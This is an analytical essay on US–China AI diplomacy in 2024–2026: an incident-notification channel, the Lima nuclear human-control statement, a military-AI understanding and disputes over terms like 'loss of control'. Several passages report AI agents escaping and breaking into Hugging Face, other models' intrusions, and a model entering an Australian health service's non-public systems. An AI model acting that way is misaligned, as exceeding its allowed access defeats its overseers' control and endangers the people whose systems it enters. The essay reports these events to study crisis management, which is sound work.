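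The design has some weaknesses that better equipment wouldn't fix. A government that warns its rival has to admit that it lost control of one of its models, which may reveal both what the model can do and how badly the laboratory guarded it. Since alerts are voluntary, the government may prefer to keep quiet. It also can't report incidents it doesn't know about, and Karson and Koh concede that neither country has a mature system for companies to report them at home. And a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to claim it was an accident. Karson and Koh would leave attacks by states to other mechanisms, but in the first hours nobody may know whether a state was behind the incident.

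### Why earlier hotlines went unanswered

China's record with crisis lines is poor. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, describe what happened when American officials tried to get through:

| Year | Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | Collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese jet | The Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
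| 2016 | Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged American radio messages, then ignored them |
| 2020 | Chinese fear of an American attack before the US election | The top American general reassured his counterpart over the military link |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | The defence secretary and the top general could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | Chinese balloon over the United States | China's defence minister refused the call |

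Their article takes its title from a Chinese objection that hotlines are like seatbelts for people who drive too fast. If Washington can always phone to smooth things over, it may feel freer to send ships and planes close to China. Chinese strategists also treat a crisis as a chance to show resolve or gain leverage, which a quick call might waste. Even when Beijing wants to answer quickly, doing so is difficult because officials below the top risk accusations of foreign influence if they talk to Americans before the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

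The seatbelt objection seems weaker for an AI accident than for a spy plane, because the accident isn't deliberate. Beijing could still object that a hotline makes it easier for American companies to rush out dangerous models. The 2020 call is a more encouraging precedent, because China took it when it feared an attack was coming. Beijing would probably also welcome a warning that a dangerous American model was about to reach China, but it might be much slower to send a warning about a Chinese one.

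Freeman and McFarland favour a text-based line, an idea they take from Ruhl, because a junior official could acknowledge a message without having to reply to it. They also point out that China often negotiates new crisis lines after a period of tension, to repair relations. Talks on the 1998 hotline, for example, followed a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996. So when Beijing agrees to an AI channel, this shows that it wants better relations with Washington, but not necessarily that it is worried about AI or intends to answer messages sent through the channel.

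### Two years without a channel

For most of the period after Ruhl's article, the two governments held no official talks on AI. No second round followed the Geneva meeting, and President Trump took office in January 2025. The talks of September 2026 were the first on AI under the new administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

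The two governments spent much of the intervening period on trade. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the tariff agreement of May 2025 named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer to lead further talks for the United States, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China. The same three people would handle AI sixteen months later. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in autumn 2025, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on their deal listed Chinese commitments on the chemicals used to make fentanyl, rare earths and retaliation against American semiconductor companies.

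The *Statement on Superintelligence* came out in October 2025, shortly before that deal, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues followed in November. Neither government is known to have proposed an incident channel by then, so the campaigns had no known proposal to displace. There is also no sign that the campaigns helped start one. The tariff dispute had to ease before officials could add anything to the agenda, and a petition about superintelligence had no obvious bearing on that.

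AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China announced that the two countries would set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent said that discussions on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors would probably begin within four to eight weeks. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) calls the summit's result "a mutually useful ambiguity", with Washington advertising deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. The AI dialogue suited both governments because it committed neither to anything specific.

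### From May to September

Bessent and He did not meet to discuss AI until 20 September, ten weeks after the eight-week mark from the end of the summit, 10 July. This period is the best place to look for harm from bold proposals, because a modest measure was finally under discussion and the loudest calls for a slowdown came in the same months.

| Date | Step towards the channel | Bold proposals since the previous step | Other business at the time |
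|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Ruhl proposes a hotline | The 2023 pause letter, a year earlier | Dispute over chip controls |
| May 2026 | Leaders agree to an AI dialogue | *Statement on Superintelligence*; draft treaty | Trade, the war with Iran, the Mythos model |
| 21 July 2026 | Press reports talks planned for September | Anthropic's conditional pause | OpenAI discloses the break-in; Kimi K3 |
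| 20 September 2026 | Bessent proposes a notification mechanism | The employees' letter | Trade, rare earths, accusations of model copying |
| 25 September 2026 | White House announces the channel | The Sanders–Casar bill | Iran, Taiwan, tariffs |

Reuters reported on 21 July that the talks had slipped to September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The employees' letter on pacing appeared a week later, so it can't have caused the delay. Anthropic's pause paper of 4 June came early enough to have caused it, but Chinese critics complained more about the company's support for export controls than about its pause, and no account of the delay mentions either. The simplest explanation is that officials tied the talks to Xi's visit, because ministers normally meet just before a summit to settle what the leaders will announce.

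Even the September date was in some doubt. Washington was accusing Chinese companies of copying American models, and the Center for American Progress noted a report that AI would not be discussed after all. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators were suspicious of the talks, arguing that Washington had asked to discuss AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They were suspicious even though the meeting was between officials and a pause was not on the agenda.

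There is good evidence that diplomatic attention was scarce. The New York meeting, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, lasted about eight hours. The two sides had to deal with tariffs, rare earth magnets and farm purchases, among other things, and they also disagreed over American pressure on Iran (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage*, 2026). A senior official told Axios that Bessent and Greer were "the point guys on China" (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). The leaders would have only a day of meetings at the White House, and the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, expected a "maintenance check" on earlier promises with few new topics.

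But trade and the war took up most of that attention, and what was left for AI went to the modest measure, the incident channel. Bessent concentrated on creating the channel during the weekend's talks, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 21 September the proposal was waiting for Trump's decision (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026, *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*). The White House announced the results of the summit late on 25 September in its *Fact Sheet* (2026).

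The announcement came five days after Bessent's proposal, so almost all of the delay of more than two years came before anyone is known to have proposed the channel. The delay happened because neither government wanted to ask for the channel, not because a larger demand had held up a hard negotiation.

### Did any government ask for a pause?

No government is known to have done so. In June, the same month as Anthropic's pause paper, Bessent told an audience in New York that the biggest risk for America on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September, at an event hosted by the conservative news site Breitbart, he said that America can't pause because China won't. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that he also said there that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on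 AI.

The Center for American Progress saw some hope in Bessent's refusal because it rested on a prediction about China, so the American answer might change if Beijing turned out to be willing. Six days later the Chinese Foreign Ministry gave his prediction some support. It pushed back against American AI companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering", according to Curi and Caputo. Both governments had now publicly dismissed the idea, and as far as anyone outside the talks knows, neither had asked the other about it.

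Someone may have raised a pause proposal in private. In its account of the New York talks, China said only that the two sides discussed "issues related to AI". But an American pause proposal would have contradicted the administration's other statements. Curi and Caputo wrote on 16 September that the administration had "flatly rejected" the industry's calls to slow down. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant to add even new guardrails at the September summit, for fear of losing the American lead.

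Neither side proposed a pause in the talks, so the channel can't have been a fallback from that demand, and discussing a pause can't have taken up the negotiators' time. The Foreign Ministry's complaint shows that the companies' campaign irritated Beijing, as people who worry about China suspecting containment would predict. But Beijing still agreed to the channel eleven days later.

Bold proposals could still have helped indirectly, by making leaders feel they had to address AI danger. To judge whether they did, we need to compare them with other possible causes of that pressure.

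### What produced the September agreement

The earliest possible cause of the channel is Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company released to a limited group in April 2026. Karson and Koh think it changed how the Trump administration saw frontier AI. They trace that change to an executive order of 2 June, which told agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of government systems, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). They also found that Mythos worried their Chinese counterparts. This matters because they expect Beijing to demand concessions for a channel unless both governments feel at risk, in which case neither gains by making it conditional on other demands. Mythos came before the May summit, so it could have helped to put AI on the leaders' agenda. None of the bold proposals of 2026 had appeared by the summit.

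The July break-in better explains the kind of measure they chose. OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its own models the same month, and both OpenAI and Anthropic briefly stopped training their new models while they strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. It was easy to imagine the next victim being Chinese. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the attack "by far the most visceral evidence" of what losing control of AI could look like.

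Bessent's proposals changed over the summer in a way that fits this explanation. In May he talked about keeping models away from criminals and terrorists, and in late August he was still previewing similar guardrails. By 20 September he was proposing that each government notify the other of AI incidents that rise to "a national security level". Such a mechanism is meant for accidents like the one in July. Still, Xiao and other experts had been suggesting incident communication since May, so the Treasury may have had the idea before OpenAI's agents got out. If a June draft of the notification mechanism surfaced, the break-in would look much less important.

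The employees' letter is less likely to have helped produce the channel. When the letter appeared, the two governments had already agreed to a dialogue, and the press had reported plans for the September talks. The administration rejected the letter's central idea, pacing, and Bessent's remarks in late August repeated what he had said in May. The letter may have kept the July incident in the news and made a safety measure more attractive to politicians. But I can't find anything in the channel's terms that comes from the letter, such as a study of ways to slow development or a duty to report large training runs. The Sanders–Casar bill is even less likely to have contributed, since its sponsors unveiled it three days after Bessent made his proposal.

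The leaders' wish for something to announce explains the timing best. Bessent noted that Trump and Xi had never met so often in a single year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), and every meeting needs results. Expectations for this one were low. A phone line is easy to set up, restricts neither country's companies and sounds responsible. At the same summit, ABC News reported, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which no AI campaign had asked for. This is consistent with both governments looking for easy ways to show that relations had improved. But the leaders had also wanted results in South Korea in 2025, and the agreements they reached there were on rare earths and fentanyl, so something else must have made AI a more useful subject by 2026.

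Most plausibly, these causes worked together. Mythos helped put AI on the agenda, the July break-in made a cross-border accident easy to imagine, and the summit set a deadline. Public campaigns may have added to the alarm, but they aren't needed to explain how the channel came about.

The order of events can't show whether bold proposals helped or delayed the channel, because such proposals came so often in 2026. From 4 June, when Anthropic published its paper, to 25 September, the most recent one was never more than eight weeks old. Whenever the two governments had signed, supporters could have credited a recent proposal, and opponents could have said it had delayed the channel. Officials also plan in private for weeks before they announce anything, so a letter published before an announcement may still have come after the decision.

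### What the governments left undefined

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected the wider dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. Chinese state media reported part of this. In *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) reported that Bessent said, more than six weeks after the summit, that the countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue.

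A week later, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's summary of the agreement did not list the work on testing that Bessent expected. The AI news from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November was an understanding, which Bessent described afterwards, that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

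The reporting threshold may be the hardest of these gaps to fill. Suppose laboratories in one country have 200 minor escapes a year and two that threaten the other country. If officials report them all, 99 percent of the alerts won't matter, and the people receiving them will soon stop responding quickly. If officials wait until they are sure an incident is serious, the warning may arrive after the damage.

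Real incidents are also hard to classify. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed people in both capitals, but it's unclear whether it endangered life or property on the scale that Karson and Koh require, or reached Bessent's "national security level". In June 2026, according to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. That incident probably falls below any sensible threshold, and the victim was in neither the US nor China. Ruhl's scenario of a runaway system from a third country might also fall outside the channel, because Bessent spoke of each government reporting incidents that involve its own models.

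In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without a shared understanding of how to respond to an alert, one side could still mistake a technical fault for an attack. For example, if Washington reports an escaped AI agent and Beijing disconnects some American networks to stop it, Washington needs to know in advance that this is a defensive step.

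### Too little, or a necessary start

Experts faulted the September summit for making no breakthroughs on trade, AI or the conflicts dividing the two countries, according to The News International's *US, China agree on AI ‘communication channel’ after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Of the five results that the Center for American Progress had asked for, the two governments agreed to the red phone, and their promise to meet again in November went some way towards the working group. They announced no definition of a "genuine security threat", no commitment to publish safety research and no joint presidential statement on loss of control.

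Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, was more favourable. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms showed an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", so that it would depend less on two leaders getting along. Karson and Koh had already argued, on practical grounds, that a channel costs little, takes time to build and is of little use if governments improvise it during an emergency. They also wanted a channel that could take on more work later.

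The agreement does nothing to make an accident less likely, as its critics say. But it's hard to see how two governments could verify a pause if they couldn't reliably tell each other that a model had escaped, so the channel seems a sensible place to begin. Whether it becomes more than an announcement depends on routine practices, such as named officials on both sides exchanging test messages every month. Given China's record, those messages may stop the next time the two countries quarrel over Taiwan or chips.

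## How the nuclear-weapons statement and shared vocabulary came about

Two other modest measures required even less of the two governments than the incident channel did. One was a promise that people, not machines, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the other was a shared set of definitions for terms such as "incident" and "loss of control". Neither restricts a company or hands over any technology, yet the promise took a year, and the definitions still bind no government after seven years of work by experts.

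### From San Francisco to Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, eight months after the open letter calling for a six-month pause. The letter may have helped put AI on the presidents' agenda, but so did the popularity of ChatGPT and Britain's AI safety summit, which both governments had attended two weeks before the meeting.

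American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and their delegations reflected different aims for the talks. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the agencies that write China's AI rules. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, and they complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, and objected strongly to American chip controls.

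The two sides issued separate accounts, both using the word "constructive", and announced no joint statement or project. Geopolitechs describes the meeting as "setting up the table", while Kimmel thinks it went badly. The second round never took place.

The statement came in Lima on 16 November 2024, a year and a day after the San Francisco meeting. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reported that Biden and Xi had both endorsed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published almost the same sentence in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). Neither leader signed anything, and the "statement" consists only of these sentences in the two separate summaries. It was still the first time the two countries had made this commitment together, as Biden's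 national security adviser told reporters in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

Accounts differ on how hard the statement was to get. MacCarthy and Schonander, who treat Lima as a model for other talks, think the governments only had to negotiate its timing and setting. But *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, describes "a year of grinding diplomacy". Both could be right if Beijing agreed with the statement from the start but saw reasons to hold it back.

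China had at least one such reason. According to the Guardian report *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide on nuclear weapon*, China has far fewer warheads than the United States and has long avoided nuclear arms talks, which Washington had been pressing it to accept for months. Chinese diplomats may have worried that a sentence about AI and nuclear weapons would lead to questions about the weapons themselves.

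So Washington was also making a larger demand, but it was for arms talks rather than a pause in AI development. That demand could have delayed the statement by making Beijing wary. It could also have helped, because in experiments by Cialdini and colleagues a large first request worked when the same person made both requests, as Washington did here. But the Americans are not known to have offered the smaller request as a concession. It seems clear that Washington did not make the statement depend on the arms talks, so Beijing could refuse the talks and still accept the statement.

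The pause campaign probably made no difference to the date of the nuclear-weapons statement. Accounts of the year don't describe it as having helped or hindered the statement. The 2023 letter was about training models more powerful than GPT-4, whereas a system for launching missiles could run on much older software.

### What the statement commits a state to

The Lima sentence is not legally binding, and Washington gave up nothing by agreeing to it. The Biden administration had already gone further in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, promising to keep a human involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China probably gave up nothing either, because the Communist Party insists on controlling the armed forces and would have little wish to let a machine order a nuclear strike.

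The American promise of 2022 is broader because it also covers the information that reaches the president. Suppose an AI system checks radar and satellite data for signs of an attack. It never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000. If a real attack is under way in one check out of a million, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. But a president who hears that the system is "99.99 percent accurate", and who has ten minutes to respond, may well believe the alarm and order a launch. Even if the alarm was false, the launch would meet the Lima sentence's requirement that a human make the decision.

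A much less dangerous version of this has reportedly happened. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television feature on whether US–China relations over AI had reached a turning point, retold a CNN report in which an intelligence analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when officers checked the intelligence report and found that AI had helped to write it. The state broadcaster had an obvious interest in an American blunder, but the story illustrates the problem, because people were in charge throughout and the error was in the information they were given.

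A promise that requires no sacrifice is also weak evidence of a government's intentions. Suppose American analysts see a 5 percent chance that China secretly plans to automate its launch decisions. If a government with such plans would make the promise as readily as one without them, the estimate should stay at 5 percent. If half of the governments with such plans would refuse, the estimate should fall to about 2.6 percent. The promise may do more good inside each government, where an officer who objects to an automated system can now point to the president's words.

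### How Sun Chenghao would extend it

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has the most developed plan for widening and deepening the Lima commitment. He sets it out in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by the centre's project team.

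China and the United States would widen the principle by encouraging Britain, France and Russia to adopt it and by taking it to the United Nations. This would be easy but would add less than it seems to, because Britain and France already joined the United States in a similar promise in 2022, at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia would be the important addition. Sun would also extend the principle to other "strategic systems with high deterrence potential". He doesn't say which systems, and suggests that experts start defining them in Track 2 talks.

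To build on the nuclear-weapons statement, officials would break nuclear weapons systems and conflict scenarios down into steps, for example detecting an attack, judging whether it is real, presenting options to the leader and transmitting an order. They would then look for the risks of using AI at each step. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that the two sides should also consider AI's benefits. Instead of a ban, they would look for red lines that both could accept.

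Deepening the commitment would address the false-alarm problem, which widening it would not, but it would also require revealing sensitive information. An American official can't assess the risk of AI in China's early-warning system without learning something about that system, and a country with a smaller arsenal relies more on secrecy to protect its weapons. Sun seems aware of this, since he advises both governments to build on the principle they already share "rather than rushing into" substantive military talks or technical cooperation.

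CNAS reached similar conclusions from the American side in May 2026. It wanted experts to work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice. It also wanted the talks to cover conventional weapons, including questions such as what should happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collides with the other's. CNAS considered military AI the most tractable subject for the two governments because both want to avoid an accidental war, whereas they are rivals in commercial AI. It also warned that Beijing has a poor record of keeping promises, such as a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity.

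### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

For two years nobody extended the Lima commitment. In May 2026 President Trump explained the general lack of progress in a Fox News interview, which Geopolitechs transcribed. He said it was "a little hard" to talk about guardrails "when we are competing with each other". His explanation was the race with China, not the people who wanted to stop it.

On 20 November, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne quoted him as saying this had "nothing to do with competition". If he is right, Trump and Xi took the step beyond nuclear weapons that Sun and CNAS had recommended in the spring.

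The size of the step is unclear because Bessent described it in different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI). Taken literally, this would cover the warship guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would be too slow. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The last version would change almost nothing, since no government is known to let software start a major operation. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

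No Chinese text known by early December 2026 confirms it. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting has Xi calling for AI to remain "under human control" and does not mention the armed forces. It attributes this call to Xi alone, whereas in 2024 the Foreign Ministry presented human control of nuclear weapons as a shared position, writing that "the two Presidents" had stressed it. The Xinhua account does say that the two sides agreed on an action plan for the relationship, so it could have listed a military understanding there too, but it did not.

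Bessent's account of the agreement may still be accurate, because Beijing's written accounts can lag behind what its leaders accept. After the Lima meeting, for example, the American account also said that both leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Foreign Ministry's English text omitted this, but CCTV News included it when it retold the meeting nearly two years later. For now, though, the evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is an American official's description of a conversation.

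The agreement may also have been improvised. The Chinese news site Phoenix's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reported that, about a week beforehand, Bessent had said he wanted a way to notify each other of risks and an exchange on how to test large models from Shenzhen. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that the leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". A principle about human involvement is much easier to agree on in one meeting than a testing standard.

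By November there were many bold proposals, but most concerned how AI is developed, and the debate about them touched only marginally on human control of weapons. The proposal closest to that subject was the treaty on autonomous weapons, which American delegates in Geneva were resisting that same week. Bessent's announcement fits the idea that pressure for a binding rule leads governments to offer a voluntary one, but it fits equally well with the possibility that, as Treasury secretary, he wanted an achievement to report from the trip. Nobody involved is known to have mentioned the Geneva talks in connection with Shenzhen.

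### Glossaries that no government has adopted

Work on shared vocabulary began before any of the bold proposals. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's security centre started a Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security in October 2019, more than three years before the pause letter. By June 2026 it had met 14 times. According to Xiao and colleagues, each side had published reports on the project and three reports on AI terminology.

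Such reports can help participants discover that they have been arguing about different things. A military officer who promises "human control" may mean that a person approves each shot, or only that a person switched the system on. If each side writes down what it means, the other can see the difference, and neither has to give way. This is easy for scholars, but governments would have to choose one meaning and abide by it, which is why the reports have had so little effect on them.

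Xiao Qian of Tsinghua included both incident communication and a dialogue on terminology in her recommendations for official talks in May 2026. Four months later the presidents agreed to a channel for incident communication but announced nothing about definitions.

### "Loss of control" and "incident"

One difficulty is that Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. An American official who proposes talks on AI safety may be thinking of models behaving in unintended ways, but the Chinese translation can also suggest national security, the usual American justification for export controls. This ambiguity may help explain why the state broadcaster demanded in August that a line be drawn around "genuine" security threats.

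The American researchers and campaigners who worry most about "loss of control" use the phrase fairly specifically, to mean an AI system that people can no longer stop or correct. Chinese officials use it more loosely. 魏, 周 and colleagues (2026), in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之二*, a Xinhua commentary on Xi's July speech about AI governance, wrote of preventing AI from slipping out of control and harming human welfare. The dangers they named were biased algorithms, feeds that show people only what they already believe, and misuse of data. They also repeated the official formula that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable". In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" has often also meant free of dependence on foreign suppliers.

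Chinese experts also differ in how they use the phrase "loss of control". Sun lists loss of control over advanced systems as a technical risk, alongside chatbots that make things up. Writers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, warn that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises, according to aisafetychina. American campaigners have similar fears, so the two countries' experts may be closer in their views to each other than to their own officials.

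If the two governments promised to report every loss of control, this gap could lead them to accuse each other of breaking the promise when both had acted in good faith. Suppose a Chinese app's recommendation algorithm spreads a false rumour about an American bank, and customers rush to withdraw their money. An official who uses the looser meaning could say that China had lost control of an AI system. An American engineer would probably disagree, because the company could switch the algorithm off at any time.

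"Incident" is harder still, because each government has its own worries. According to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, the two sides were considering three kinds of risk before the May summit: the failure of a frontier model, an autonomous weapon that behaves unexpectedly, and a large attack by terrorists or criminals using an open-source model. Engineers would handle the first, armed forces the second and police the third. China's industry ministry might also count it as an incident when an American programming tool sends users' data abroad, and American officials might count the copying of American models.

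A definition of "incident" based on causes would probably fail when officials most needed it. The Fudan researchers warn that governments will find it increasingly hard to tell a malfunction from an accidental escalation or a deliberate attack. If "incident" means an accident, officials have to know that nobody intended the event before they report it. A definition based on effects would be easier to apply. For instance, the governments could agree to report any AI agent that enters a power company's or a bank's network in the other country, and determine intent later.

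Bold proposals might do more harm to agreement on shared definitions than to the nuclear statement, because negotiators would fight harder over a word that could trigger a ban or a halt. So far this is only a plausible worry. Accounts of the terminology work don't attribute its slow progress to campaigners, and the work had the same trouble reaching governments before the campaigns began.

### Two names for one technology

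In September 2026 the two governments disagreed about what to call AI. Trump disliked the word "artificial" because to him it meant fake, and he wanted to call the technology "super intelligence". American officials used the new name throughout their briefing on the Washington summit, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CBS News reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the term.

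The Chinese announcements kept the term "AI", as in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two governments' texts together, and they are almost identical apart from this term. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

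When a reporter asked about the difference on 26 September, the Foreign Ministry replied that China respected the American choice. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the spokesperson called for more exchanges "to seek consensus", which implies that the two governments had not yet reached one. In the Chinese original, reported for the state broadcaster in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (赵, 2026), the spokesperson said that China respects the American side's *tifa*, or chosen official formulation. The reply thus politely treated the term as the Americans' own. Three days later, Trump ordered the US government to stop using "artificial intelligence".

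The American announcement claimed more agreement than the Chinese one did, and this was not the only time.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch decisions (Lima, 2024) | Both leaders affirmed human control | Both presidents stressed human control |
| Military AI in general (Lima, 2024) | Both leaders stressed prudence | Absent from the Foreign Ministry's English text; state television included it in 2026 |
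| The technology's name (Washington, 2026) | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | China respects the American term and writes "AI" |
| Military decisions (Shenzhen, 2026) | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved | Xi called for human control of AI, without mentioning the military |

Only the first row has matching texts, so it is the only one that either government could easily hold the other to.

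The dispute over the name did not delay the incident channel, because everyone knew both names referred to the same technology. But it made the vocabulary more confusing, because campaigners, scientists and the Sanders–Casar bill already used "superintelligence" for something that does not yet exist. In the US government's new usage, a ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on every chatbot. An official who wants to discuss the campaigners' fear with Beijing now needs another word for it.

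Bold proposals were more prominent that month than at any earlier point in this history. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for the United States and China to cooperate on pacing. Both governments attacked such ideas at first, for opposite reasons. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump described fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win, while Chinese leaders and state media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to help America win. Neither complaint concerned the name. The only reason Trump gave for changing it was that he disliked the word "artificial", though the new term also makes a ban on superintelligence sound absurd.

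### Why free measures still take time

The timing of the leaders' meetings explains the dates of the nuclear and military commitments better than any campaign does. Biden and Xi agreed to talks around the 2023 Asia-Pacific summit and made the nuclear statement at the 2024 summit. Bessent's understanding came from the 2026 summit. Trump and Xi met in Busan at the time of the 2025 summit, and China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but according to CNAS they did not discuss it in depth. People rarely push hard for a measure that requires no concessions, so it tends to be delayed until the two presidents need an agreement to announce.

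A statement like this may also be delayed because one side hopes to get something in return. China had no known objection to human control of nuclear weapons in May 2024, but its diplomats came to Geneva to complain about chips. As long as they thought the Americans wanted a statement badly enough to offer something for it, they had a reason to withhold agreement. That reason weakened as Biden's term ran out. By the Lima meeting, Trump had won the election and Biden could no longer promise much in return.

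Bold proposals can therefore do little to speed up or slow down this kind of agreement. A single sentence takes little time to negotiate, needs almost no trust, and contains no number that a high opening demand could push up. Critics of such talks think the results are worth about as much as the small effort they take. According to Fudan University, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, regards AI at these summits as decoration for the leaders' meetings. That seems too harsh for Lima, which gave Sun and CNAS a principle to build on, but it may prove fair for Shenzhen.

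The next steps would place burdens on both governments. Sun's step-by-step review of nuclear command would require disclosures, and a working definition of "incident" would oblige each government to report its own companies' failures. If bold proposals affect US–China diplomacy on AI, the effect is more likely to appear in these steps, because they will require time and trust that officials could use for something else.
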